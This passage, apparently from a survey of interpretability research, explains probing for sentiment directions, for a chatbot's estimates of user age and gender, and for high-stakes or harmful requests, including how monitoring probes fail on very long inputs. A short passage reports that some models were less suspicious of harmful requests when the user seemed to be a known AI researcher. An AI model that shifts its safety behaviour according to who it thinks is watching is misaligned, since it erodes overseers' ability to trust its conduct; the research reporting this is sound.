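| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Principal component analysis | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

DAS reversed the model's judgement three times as often as logistic regression or the difference of means, although all three methods had seemed to find the same direction. Part of this gap comes from counting flips instead of measuring how far the output moved. A shift of 100% seems to mean that the output moves from the recipient's answer to the donor's, so a flip needs a shift of about 50%. DAS moved the output by 47% on average, and about half of the phrases flipped. Logistic regression moved it about two thirds as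 far, by 31%, but few phrases flipped.

The angle between the directions also affects how well a swap works. Suppose the model uses direction *u* and two inputs differ only along *u*. If a researcher swaps their activations along another direction with a cosine similarity of *c* to *u*, the reading along *u* moves only *c*² of the way to the donor's. With *c* = 0.87, this is 0.76, so the swap loses about a quarter of its effect. The real loss may be different, because the similarities come from GPT-2 and the flips from Pythia. Real phrases also differ in many ways besides sentiment, and a slightly wrong direction transfers some of those differences instead.

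Even DAS left almost half of the judgements unchanged. This is unsurprising because the paired phrases had little in common except their length, so a strong word in one could line up with "the" in the other. When the researchers let DAS swap two directions at once, its success rate on the Treebank fell to 49.0%, and with three it fell to 39.4%, though it stayed above 95% on the toy reviews. The extra directions probably fitted peculiarities of the toy reviews.

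### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues traced the toy-review task through the smallest GPT-2 and found that the model produces its final answer partly by drawing directly on the emotional words and partly by drawing on sentiment it has gathered at the last "movie" in the prompt. They call this pattern the "summarization motif". A *summary token* is a token with little meaning of its own, such as a comma, at which a model stores information about the preceding text. Vision transformers do something similar with patches of blank background.

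They studied summary tokens more closely with stories about two people, which require the model to keep track of who feels what. In one story, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both are invited to a grand gala. The story ends with "John feels very", and they compare the model's logits for "excited" and "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do this task.

In this model, several *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up attention, drew mainly on the comma after the statement of John's feelings. To find out how much the comma mattered, the researchers patched in activations from a story with the feelings reversed. They kept the attention pattern fixed, so later positions drew on each earlier position to the same extent as before, and only the information there changed. Otherwise, the model could have stopped attending to the altered commas.

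Replacing the phrases before the commas, but not the commas themselves, lowered the difference between the two logits by 38%. Replacing only the two commas lowered it by 37%, and replacing the phrases and commas together lowered it by 75%, the sum of the separate effects. The commas therefore contributed about as much as the words that state the feelings.

The next experiment put distance between the feelings and the question. In these stories the statements ended with full stops, and the researchers inserted irrelevant text about hats and bicycles after each one. They then divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them:

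| Irrelevant tokens after each statement | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 extra tokens, the full stops mattered 15% more than the phrases. The ratio does not show whether the full stops became more important or the phrases less so. Factors other than distance also affect the ratio, since the commas in the earlier stories had a ratio of 0.97 without any irrelevant text.

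### Removing the direction from real reviews

Patching shows that sentiment at a comma can affect the answer. To test how much the model depends on it in real reviews, Tigges and colleagues removed it. They selected Treebank reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then they ablated the DAS direction:

| What they removed | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in logit difference |
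|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, every token and layer | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Everything specific to each comma | 81% | 17% |
| Random directions, every token | Above 99% | Less than 1% |

The third row shows the effect of replacing each comma's activation with the average activation of all the commas in the data. This replacement did hardly more damage than removing the sentiment direction alone, so almost everything the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along that direction.

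The paper's abstract gives different figures for the same results. It reports that the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy, and that 36% was due to the commas. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%, so the model had only 50 points to lose:

(100 − 62) / (100 − 50) = 76%

(100 − 82) / (100 − 50) = 36%

The 36% is part of the 76%, so the commas account for 18 of the 38 points lost, or 47%. Tigges and colleagues therefore attribute nearly half of the direction's effect to the commas. In their logit difference results, the commas' share is only a quarter, a fall of 18% out of 71%. Accuracy may exaggerate the role of commas if many reviews were so close to the boundary that a small change moved them across it.

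Removing random directions is also a weaker control than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction holds almost none of an activation, so removing it changes very little. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in two small Qwen models. They computed directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, and removed them all at once. Accuracy on tweets fell by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger, but by less than one point when they removed random directions. However, the emotion directions made up 4.7% and 8.1% of the squared size of the activations, while the random ones made up only 0.8% and 0.35%.

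Khan and colleagues then scaled down the removal of the emotion directions until it changed the activation as much as removing random directions did. On tweets, this lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random directions. On film reviews, the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Yet a probe that used only the eight emotion readings classified the tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy, nearly as well as a probe that used the full activation.

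This stricter test probably understates how much the models rely on emotion. Because squared size grows with the square of the fraction removed, making the changes equal in size means removing only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger, leaving the rest available. Full removal probably overstates this reliance, because such a large change may do damage of its own. Khan and colleagues conclude that the models are sensitive to these directions, but not that they have a specifically emotional mechanism. Most of the sentiment direction for tweets lay within the space of the emotion directions, so the damage may come from removing plain sentiment.

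*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) included a random direction of matched size as a control from the start. In three language models, removing an axis that runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions made sentiment harder to read, while removing the random direction did not. The sentiment labels came from a separate probe on the activations, not from the models' own answers, so the experiment shows where sentiment can be read there. The paper cautions that "causal" has only a narrow meaning here.

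### Punctuation in other models

Later studies confirm that punctuation holds much information about the text before it. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) trained a second model to reconstruct all the preceding text from the activations at a single token. In every model examined from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns.

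McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ran a similar test on the full stop in seven language models. A decoder given only the full stop's activation reproduced simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. It usually reproduced more than 85% of word lists and more than half of complicated sentences, with a single wrong word counted as a failure. The activation at a full stop can therefore record who did what to whom, which a model needs to attach feelings to the right person. Other researchers have found that the truth of a statement can also be decoded from the activation at its closing punctuation.

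None of this shows that a model uses what is stored there, as McCoy and colleagues point out about their own decoder. Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted the punctuation from the input. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points in four models. On a test that hides facts in long stretches of irrelevant text, it fell by 2.9 to 5.1 points. The larger loss on long texts fits the finding that Pythia relied more on full stops over longer distances. But text without punctuation is also harder to parse, so accuracy may have fallen because the models lost grammatical cues rather than stored information.

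Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, changed the activations rather than the text. They trained three models to answer logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer, they set the activations at the full stops and question mark to zero, to test whether they were necessary. They then kept only those activations, to test whether they were sufficient.

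| Model | Layers in which punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek, 1.3 billion parameters | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | None |

Even GPT-2's result depends heavily on the question mark, which was necessary and sufficient by itself in the last five layers. The question mark comes at the end of the prompt, where a model must gather the information it needs to answer in any case. The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers.

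Swapping activations between puzzles gives better evidence that full stops act as summaries. When Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from another puzzle, DeepSeek's answers matched the other puzzle about 60% of the time at one early layer, but only about 20% at most others. The effect also peaked at an early layer in GPT-2, but the swap hardly affected Gemma's answers.

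The role of punctuation varies widely between models. McCoy and colleagues could decode whole sentences from the full stop in a much larger Gemma, which suggests that such information can be present there even though a smaller Gemma made little use of it. Tigges and colleagues expected summaries to matter more as models handle longer texts, but GPT-2 relied on punctuation the most of the three models and can handle the least text. However, the puzzles did not involve sentiment, and setting activations to zero can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to lost information.

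Using every token is safest for someone who only wants to read sentiment. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) did this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared simple average and maximum pooling with learned weights for each token and layer.

| Method | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Type of emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 77.6% | 84.0% | 44.6% |
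| Simple pooling | 94.1% | 92.3% | 69.2% |
| Learned weights | 95.1% | 94.4% | 84.6% |

Learned weights helped little with sentiment, which is consistent with its cues mostly adding up, but they helped far more with naming the emotion. The probes did much better than the model's own answers, another sign that a model can hold more information about sentiment than it uses when asked.

### A shared direction and a large remainder

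"The notification was inadequately communicated" and "we got a confusing message" are both complaints, but the first is formal and the second casual. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, asked whether a single sentiment direction can describe both. They used GPT-4o to write texts on 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a booking. Each event has a good and a bad outcome, and each outcome has eight versions, four that vary the tone (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four that vary the audience (specialists, the general public, children and peers), for a total of 3,536 texts.

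They ran the texts through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each event and style, they subtracted the activation of the negative text from that of the positive one:

Δ = h(positive) − h(negative)

Both texts describe the same event in the same style, so subtracting one activation from the other removes whatever the event and style add equally to both. The average of these differences over 155 events, scaled to length one, is the shared sentiment direction *B*.

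When Du and colleagues averaged the differences for 33 new events, the result pointed almost exactly along *B*, with typical cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. But for individual pairs of texts, *B* typically captured only 17% to 30% of the squared size of the difference. After they removed it, 83% to 91% of the length remained. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because length is the square root of squared size.)

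These results are compatible because averaging cancels what varies between pairs. Suppose the difference is (1, 2) for every formal pair and (1, −2) for every casual pair. With equal numbers of each, the average difference is (1, 0). It is also (1, 0) for a new set of events with the same balance, so the cosine similarity between the two averages is 1. Yet each individual difference has a squared length of 1 + 4 = 5, and the shared direction accounts for only 1 of the 5, or 20%. In this example, the remainder also depends on the tone, since it is positive for formal pairs and negative for casual ones.

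The real remainders also contained information about style. Du and colleagues removed the part along *B* and matched each remainder to the nearest tone or audience average. Accuracy was above the level that shuffled labels would almost never exceed, by 11 to 36 percentage points for tone and 5 to 33 points for audience. Much of the remainder may still come from the particular event or wording rather than style. Some of the style information may be vocabulary, because formal and casual writers complain in different words.

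Next, they erased the three directions that best separated the tones, or the audiences, and measured how much of the corresponding structure was left in the new events:

| Model | Tone structure left | Audience structure left |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 46% | 54% |
| Mistral | 54% | 64% |
| Gemma | 50% | 61% |

Erasing three random directions left essentially all of the structure, and erasing directions computed from shuffled labels left 97% to 99%. The style information is therefore fairly compact, though three directions do not contain all of it. The researchers erased the directions from stored differences rather than from a running model, so the test shows where the information is but cannot show whether the models use it.

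To test for an effect on behaviour, they steered Llama. They computed a direction for each tone from the average difference between texts in that tone and texts in all four, then removed any part of it that lay along *B*. They prompted Llama for a sentence in one tone about an event with a good or bad outcome, while steering it towards another tone. GPT-4o compared the results with outputs from four controls: no steering, a random direction, a wrong tone and the opposite tone. It chose the steered sentence in 92.8% of 608 comparisons, and 98.7% of the steered sentences kept the requested outcome. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the steered sentence was chosen in 93.6% of comparisons.

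The formal-casual direction also worked on text by a human writer. It ordered the two sentences correctly in 18 of 20 pairs, compared with about 10 for random directions.

So tone can change while sentiment stays the same. But the steering directions came from differences between tones, not from the remainders of the differences between positive and negative texts. Their success shows that Llama responds to a tone direction orthogonal to sentiment, but doesn't quite show that the remainder shapes how Llama expresses sentiment. The prompt also stated the outcome, which would have helped Llama keep it.

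The push was also very large. Its length was 50 times the activation's root mean square, which is the activation's length divided by the square root of its number of entries. Activations in a Llama of this scale usually have 4,096 entries, which would make the push 50/64, or 78%, of the activation's length. Khan and colleagues never steered by more than 5%. The effect of such a large push is weak evidence that Llama relies on the direction in ordinary use.

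## A chatbot's estimate of its user's age and education

Writing contains clues about its writer. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with revision, worries about what their parents will say and wants a birthday present for under £10 is probably a teenager. None of these messages mentions age, and an adult could have sent any one of them.

The evidence adds up over the conversation. Suppose that one user in five is a teenager, so the odds that a user is a teenager are 1 to 4, and that a teenager is twice as likely as an adult to send each of four messages. If the messages are independent, each one doubles the odds. One message gives odds of 2 to 4, or a probability of 33%, and all four give 16 to 4, or 80%. With any three of them, the probability is still 67%.

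A user's age is also a fact outside the text, so the model's estimate of it can be wrong. If a retired teacher asks about video games, the model may classify the user as a teenager. A probe that outputs "teenager" then correctly identifies the model's estimate, even though the user is much older.

### Reading probes and control probes

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such assumptions in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. The model is now several generations old, but a lot of later work builds on the study.

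The researchers needed conversations with users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they generated them by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with an assigned attribute, which served as the label. Each attribute had between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations. Another model can check such labels by guessing the attribute from the conversation, but its agreement would only show that the attribute can be inferred from the text, not that real people with that attribute write this way.

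Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe, which differ in the token they use:

- A *reading probe* uses the activation at the end of an added sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", where the model is about to name the attribute.
- A *control probe* uses the activation at the end of the user's own message, where the model is about to answer.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a re-examination of several well-known probing studies, lists their accuracies:

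| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Guessing the commonest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 33% |

To steer the chatbot towards a group, the researchers multiplied the probe's weights for that group by a number *N* and added the result to the activations in several layers. The control probes were better than the reading probes at changing the chatbot's answers as intended, although they were less accurate for all four attributes. They probably steered better because their directions came from a different point in the text. At the end of the added sentence, the model is preparing to produce a word such as "teenager", so a reading probe can succeed by detecting that word, but pushing the model towards the word is not the same as making it write for a teenager. A control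 probe has to rely on the information the model has when it starts its answer.

A later experiment fits this explanation. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) steered newer models with probes trained at the end of the same added sentence. As they raised *N*, the answers referred to the user's group more and more, until they contained only its name. Bajwa and Poesio, who studied deception, found a similar gap between reading and steering.

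### The dashboard

Chen and colleagues displayed the probes' estimates on a dashboard beside the chat. Participants in their user study talked to the chatbot and watched its estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status change in real time. They could also steer the model by overriding an estimate and see how its answers changed.

Seeing the estimates helped participants expose biased behaviour and feel more in control. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández cite the study as evidence that the model gives longer and more detailed answers to users it assumes are men than to women.

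The override lets a user ask the same question under two estimates and compare the answers. But it may push the model harder than an ordinary conversation ever does, so a difference in the answers doesn't show how the model treats real men and women. A user's greater sense of control is also no evidence that the estimates were accurate.

### Stereotypes in the training conversations

The main doubt about the probes is that they were trained on conversations with invented users. A language model playing an older woman may talk about knitting and grandchildren. A probe trained on such conversations could learn the stereotype and fail on a real woman of the same age who asks about motorcycles. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández argue that most of the information about the users in these conversations comes from stereotypes.

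Garg tested how well the wording alone predicts a user's attributes. He trained a classifier on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters from the same conversations, without using a language model. It predicted age with 98% accuracy, gender with 92%, education with 97% and socioeconomic status with 96%. Every reading probe's accuracy was within the classifier's margin of error, and every control probe scored below the classifier.

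Garg measures how much a probe adds by the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

share = (probe accuracy − word-count accuracy) / (1 − word-count accuracy)

For gender, this share is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter. But the gap between 0.92 and 1 is only eight percentage points, so a small error in either accuracy would change the share a lot. Garg therefore relies on the direct comparison.

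Garg's classifier was less accurate when he trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's. Accuracy was 88% for age, 90% for socioeconomic status and 76% for gender. He concludes that part of the signal comes from the style of the model that wrote the conversations. But for gender, a classifier trained on Llama's conversations reached only 77%, so the lower score may be mostly because Llama's conversations reveal gender less clearly.

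The chatbot may still have an internal estimate of its user despite these results. Its only information about the user comes from the text, so when the text reveals the answer, a word count and a real internal estimate can both succeed, and the probes' accuracy cannot distinguish between them. The steering results are separate evidence, since a word count cannot change the chatbot's answer, but they do not show whether the direction represents a person's age or a stereotype of it.

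### What persists over six rounds

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández built 14,000 conversations from templates to separate stereotypes from stated facts. A simulated user either states their group ("I am a 16-year-old") or gives no personal information, then asks for advice in six further rounds. The questions mention foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotyped, such as miso soup for Asian users. They studied versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained their probes on the introductions alone and included a "no information" class.

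The models mostly retained what users stated. After six rounds of neutral questions, the probes still identified the stated group more than 90% of the time in Llama, but their accuracy for age in OLMo fell to 67%.

Stereotyped questions changed the probe's readings even when users had stated nothing about themselves. In Gemma, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. In Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When the user asked directly, "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group, but the assumption appeared in their answers to less direct requests. For example, when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian items asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

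Stereotypes could also override a stated identity. When users gave their gender and then mentioned interests associated with another, the probe assigned the wrong gender to as many as 38.6% of them in Llama. Steering towards the stated group largely corrected this. When users had not stated an identity, steering towards "no information" did not work, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

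The probe readings may be unreliable because the probes were trained only on introductions. In neutral conversations, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", although nothing in the text suggested a child. The festival story is better evidence that stereotypes affect the model because it does not depend on a probe.

### Tests on real users

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, studied chatbot conversations with real people who had reported their own attributes. Of these, 8,011 came from PRISM, a collection with 1,500 participants in 75 countries, and 26,521 came from another collection with 1,220 participants in India and the United States.

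They trained new probes on these conversations, using the last token in every layer of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, and scored them by *macro F1*. For each group, this measure combines the share of the probe's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. It then averages over the groups, so small groups count as much as large ones. The highest scores were around 40 out of 100 when the probe chose among all the groups, and around 70 when it chose between two groups of equal size. The probes usually beat guessing in some of the later layers, but their scores were far below the accuracies on invented users.

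Asking a stronger model directly was no more successful. Kimi K2.6, a large open model, identified the gender of PRISM users 58.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for always guessing the most common group. It did worse than that baseline on age (50.5% against 52.8%) and education (33.0% against 59.7%). Each test used a single conversation, so a longer history might reveal more.

This suggests that real conversations contain much weaker clues than the invented ones, but it does not show which clues the original probes detect. To find out, researchers could apply probes trained on invented users to real users who do not fit the stereotype, such as pensioners who ask about video games and teenagers who ask about gardening. A probe that relies on the stereotype would classify the pensioners as young and the teenagers as old, which is worse than guessing, while one that detects other signs of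 age should still do better than guessing. Comparing the probe with a word-count classifier trained on the same invented users would show whether it detects anything beyond the wording.

Even this test would compare the probe's output with the user's actual age and education, when it may be better to compare it with the model's estimate of them. Researchers would also have to ask the model for its estimate for each user, to tell whether an error comes from the probe or from the model.

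### Probes for what the model assumes

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used the model's own answers as the target. Their data were about 27,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection and 31,000 adversarial prompts. They asked three models multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, from gender and income to the intent behind a request, and rotated the options to cancel any preference for a particular letter.

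They then compared probes trained on these answers from the model with probes trained on explicit cues placed before ordinary tasks. The cue-trained probes had a macro F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar cues, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the collected conversations. The answer-trained probes scored 0.70 to 0.72 on those conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the cues. A near-perfect score on explicit cues is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will detect a model's assumptions elsewhere. However, more than half of the collection consists of adversarial prompts, so these figures do not describe ordinary chats alone.

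Holmov and colleagues also trained a representation specifically for steering:

1. Run the model on a conversation and take the activation *h* at its last token.
2. Compress it with a matrix *A* into a list of 128 numbers, v = Ah.
3. Ask a copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation, a question about the user. Use another matrix, *B*, to add the list to the copy's activation *s*: s' = s + Bv.
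4. Adjust *A* and *B* until the copy's answers match those of the model that saw the conversation.

Probes on the full activations read the model's assumptions slightly better than probes on the 128 numbers, but the 128 numbers worked better for steering. In Llama 3.1, steering with the difference between group means changed 78% of the model's answers about the user when computed from the 128 numbers, but only 21% when computed from full activations. A random direction of the same size changed 13%.

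This shows more clearly why a probe that can read an assumption may not be good at controlling the answer. Much of what helps the probe recognise the assumption may have no effect on the answer, while step 4 selects directions for their effect. The method also has an advantage in this comparison because it is both trained and tested on questions about the user. Steering one attribute changed 37% of answers about the others, so the method was not perfectly selective.

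### Whether the estimate changes ordinary advice

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues measured how Llama, Gemma and Qwen 3.6 respond when real users ask for advice. To the end of each real conversation, they added questions about salary, medical care, benefits, law and politics, with 50 questions on each subject. One question described a job offer and asked what starting salary to request.

Many differences between demographic groups were statistically significant but small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On the yes-or-no subjects, the largest gap was 4.86 percentage points, or about two questions in 50. But individual conversations could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

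The topic of the conversation explained more. The table gives the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two PRISM users:

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194, while changing the group adds only $4 to $25. Topics can still disadvantage a group. Younger participants talked more about looking for work, and the models recommended lower salaries after such conversations, so a model could give younger people worse advice without estimating anyone's age. But topic explains only part of the influence of demographic attributes, because including it in the researchers' statistical model reduced that influence by just 15%.

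Comparing users by their real group can also hide the effect of a mistaken estimate. Suppose a model recommends $2,000 less to anyone it assumes is young, and guesses correctly for 60% of users in each group. Then 60% of young users and 40% of older users receive the lower figure, so the group averages differ by only 0.2 × $2,000 = $400. The model's estimate could therefore have a large effect even though the gaps between real groups are small. Steering that estimate in real conversations, with the topic and question fixed, would measure the effect directly.

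The participants came from data-labelling platforms, many started from a set prompt, and the advice questions were unrelated to the conversations before them. In everyday use, a model may have much better evidence about its user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *user awareness in frontier models* that coding tools such as Claude Code give the model the user's email address. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, some leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5, reported less confidence about their own behaviour and were less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects varied with the model and the researcher it recognised.

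## The intent and stakes of a request

"How much is too much?" is an ordinary question after a conversation about salt in bread dough. It is urgent if the user has just written that a toddler got into the paracetamol, and sinister if the user has been complaining about a flatmate and asking which medicines have no taste. The words are the same each time, so a model can tell the cases apart only from the earlier messages.

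Four properties of such a request are easy to confuse:

- *Intent* is what the user means to do with the answer. Like a user's age, it is a fact outside the text, so a model can only estimate it.
- *Harmfulness* is whether the requested content could help someone to cause harm, whoever asks for it. A novelist researching a poisoning means no harm, but the answer could still help a poisoner.
- *Stakes* are how much could go wrong as a result of the answer. The toddler's parent has good intentions, but the stakes are very high.
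- *Refusal* is the model's decision not to answer. Models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones.

In many collections of test prompts, the harmful requests are also ill-meant and high-stakes, and models usually refuse them. A probe trained on such a collection could be detecting any of these four properties.

### A probe for stakes

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect stakes alone. They call an interaction high-stakes if its text indicates that the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. Their probes use activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B.

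GPT-4o wrote the training messages. When the researchers simply asked it for examples, it relied too much on particular words to convey the stakes, so they used a longer procedure:

1. GPT-4o invents pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes.
2. It writes user messages for each situation in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles.
3. It rates the stakes of each message, and its own confidence, from 1 to 10. The researchers discard messages with a stakes rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8.
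4. A word-count classifier identifies messages that words such as "minor" or "trivial" give away, and the researchers discard those too.

One of the remaining low-stakes messages is a furious complaint about friends who can't decide where to have dinner. A probe that only detected emotional language would wrongly label it high-stakes.

The six test sets contain 6,461 examples from other sources, including chatbot conversations, medical notes and posts about mental health. Half the examples in each set are high-stakes. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, which is good evidence that they learned more than the style of the training messages. However, GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of stakes. McKenzie and colleagues labelled some examples by hand and found substantial agreement with GPT-4o, sometimes more than two human annotators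 had with each other.

They compared the probes with language models that read the conversation and classify it. The probes performed about as well as models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but the largest models did better. The gap was clearer when they allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes conversations. The best probe then caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model 55%.

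When high-stakes conversations are rare, most of the probe's alarms can be false even at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are high-stakes, the probe catches 430 of them but also flags 990 of the other 99,000, so fewer than a third of its alarms are correct.

The advantage of a probe is that it needs little computation. The attention probe, described below, needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. This comparison assumes that Llama-3.3-70B is already running to answer the user, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation.

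McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using a probe as a first filter. They sent a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model only the 40% of conversations the probe was least certain about, and the combination performed as well as the model did when it was given all the conversations. The probe also improved considerably when they added as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used.

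### Five ways to pool five tokens

The same probe can give different verdicts depending on how it combines its scores for individual tokens. Let *s_t* = *w·h_t* be the score of token *t* in a text of *n* tokens. Besides mean and last-token pooling, a probe can use *maximum pooling*, which takes the highest score:

score = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_n)

*Softmax pooling* takes a weighted average in which higher-scoring tokens have more weight:

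score = Σ a_t s_t, where a_t = exp(s_t/φ) / Σ exp(s_j/φ)

The second sum runs over all tokens. The temperature φ controls how unequal the weights are. With a very small φ the result is close to the maximum, and with a very large φ it is close to the mean. McKenzie and colleagues used φ = 5.

*Attention pooling* learns two directions. The query direction *q* determines how much a token counts, and the value direction *v* determines what it counts towards:

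score = Σ a_t (v·h_t), where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ exp(q·h_j)

Suppose a probe scores four short messages as follows, with one token per word. The first three are high-stakes. The third is the question about the toddler, and its scores cover only the question itself.

| Message | Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Last token | Softmax, φ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler drank bleach, any advice? | −1, 0, 6, −1, −1 | 0.6 | 6 | −1 | 2.6 |
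| Dad seems hot and confused | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| How much is too much? | −1, −1, −1, 0, 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Use the emergency exit, please | −2, −1, 5, −1, −2 | −0.2 | 5 | −2 | 1.6 |

Mean pooling gives its highest score to the message about the confused father, maximum pooling to the message about bleach, and last-token pooling to the question. If the cut-off is 1, mean pooling misses two of the three high-stakes messages and last-token pooling misses the one about bleach. Maximum and softmax pooling catch all three but also flag the message about the emergency exit.

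Mean pooling suits properties indicated by many weak cues, if the texts are of similar length. Maximum pooling suits properties that one short passage can establish, but every extra token adds another chance of a false positive. Last-token pooling suits properties that depend on how parts of the text relate, if the model has gathered the relevant information at the last token.

Attention pooling can separate a striking word from an important one. If the value scores for the last message are those in the table, and the query readings are 3 at "exit" and 0 elsewhere, then "exit" receives 83% of the weight and the score falls to about −0.8. But a trained attention probe won't necessarily learn such weights. McKenzie and colleagues built one that flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors until they deleted the word "emergency".

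On their six test sets, attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, and about equally well, while last-token pooling consistently did poorly. Maximum pooling came close to the best methods on one set of medical dialogues, where they suspect that particular words determine the stakes. They think that stakes usually depend on context from all the tokens, which would explain why mean pooling works so well.

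Averaging is sensitive to which tokens it includes. Bajwa and Poesio, who also cover stakes in their comparison of probes and steering, left out the fixed tokens that mark chat turns. These made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and diluted the signal.

Learned weights matter more for toxic requests. Meyoyan and Del Corro measured F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, on a collection of real chatbot prompts. Simple pooling scored 73.5%, one set of learned weights scored 80.5% and a larger attention probe scored 84.5%. One plausible reason is that a short phrase can make a long prompt toxic.

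### Short requests in very long inputs

A method that works on a short message can fail on a long one. Suppose 50 tokens of a request each score 5, every other token in the input scores −1, and attention gives each of the 50 tokens 1,000 times the weight of any other. In an input of 1,000 tokens, attention pooling gives a score of 4.9. In an input of a million tokens, the 50 tokens have about 5% of the total weight, and the score falls to −0.7. The unweighted mean for the longer input is almost exactly −1.

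Maximum pooling still gives 5, but it causes more false alarms on longer inputs. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cut-off, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a harmless input of 1,000 tokens and 63% for one of a million tokens.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found both problems in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on inputs that combined a short request with very long code. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

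| Method | Harmful requests missed | False alarms on harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, in a probe trained with attention | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention in short windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The compromise that worked applies attention pooling within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. Harmless text elsewhere therefore cannot dilute a strong passage, and a single odd token has less influence than under maximum pooling. Training on long inputs worked about as well but required 22 times the resources.

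The figures for maximum pooling also depend on the cut-offs, which Kramár and colleagues chose using short prompts. A higher cut-off would reduce the false alarms, though it might increase the number of harmful requests missed.

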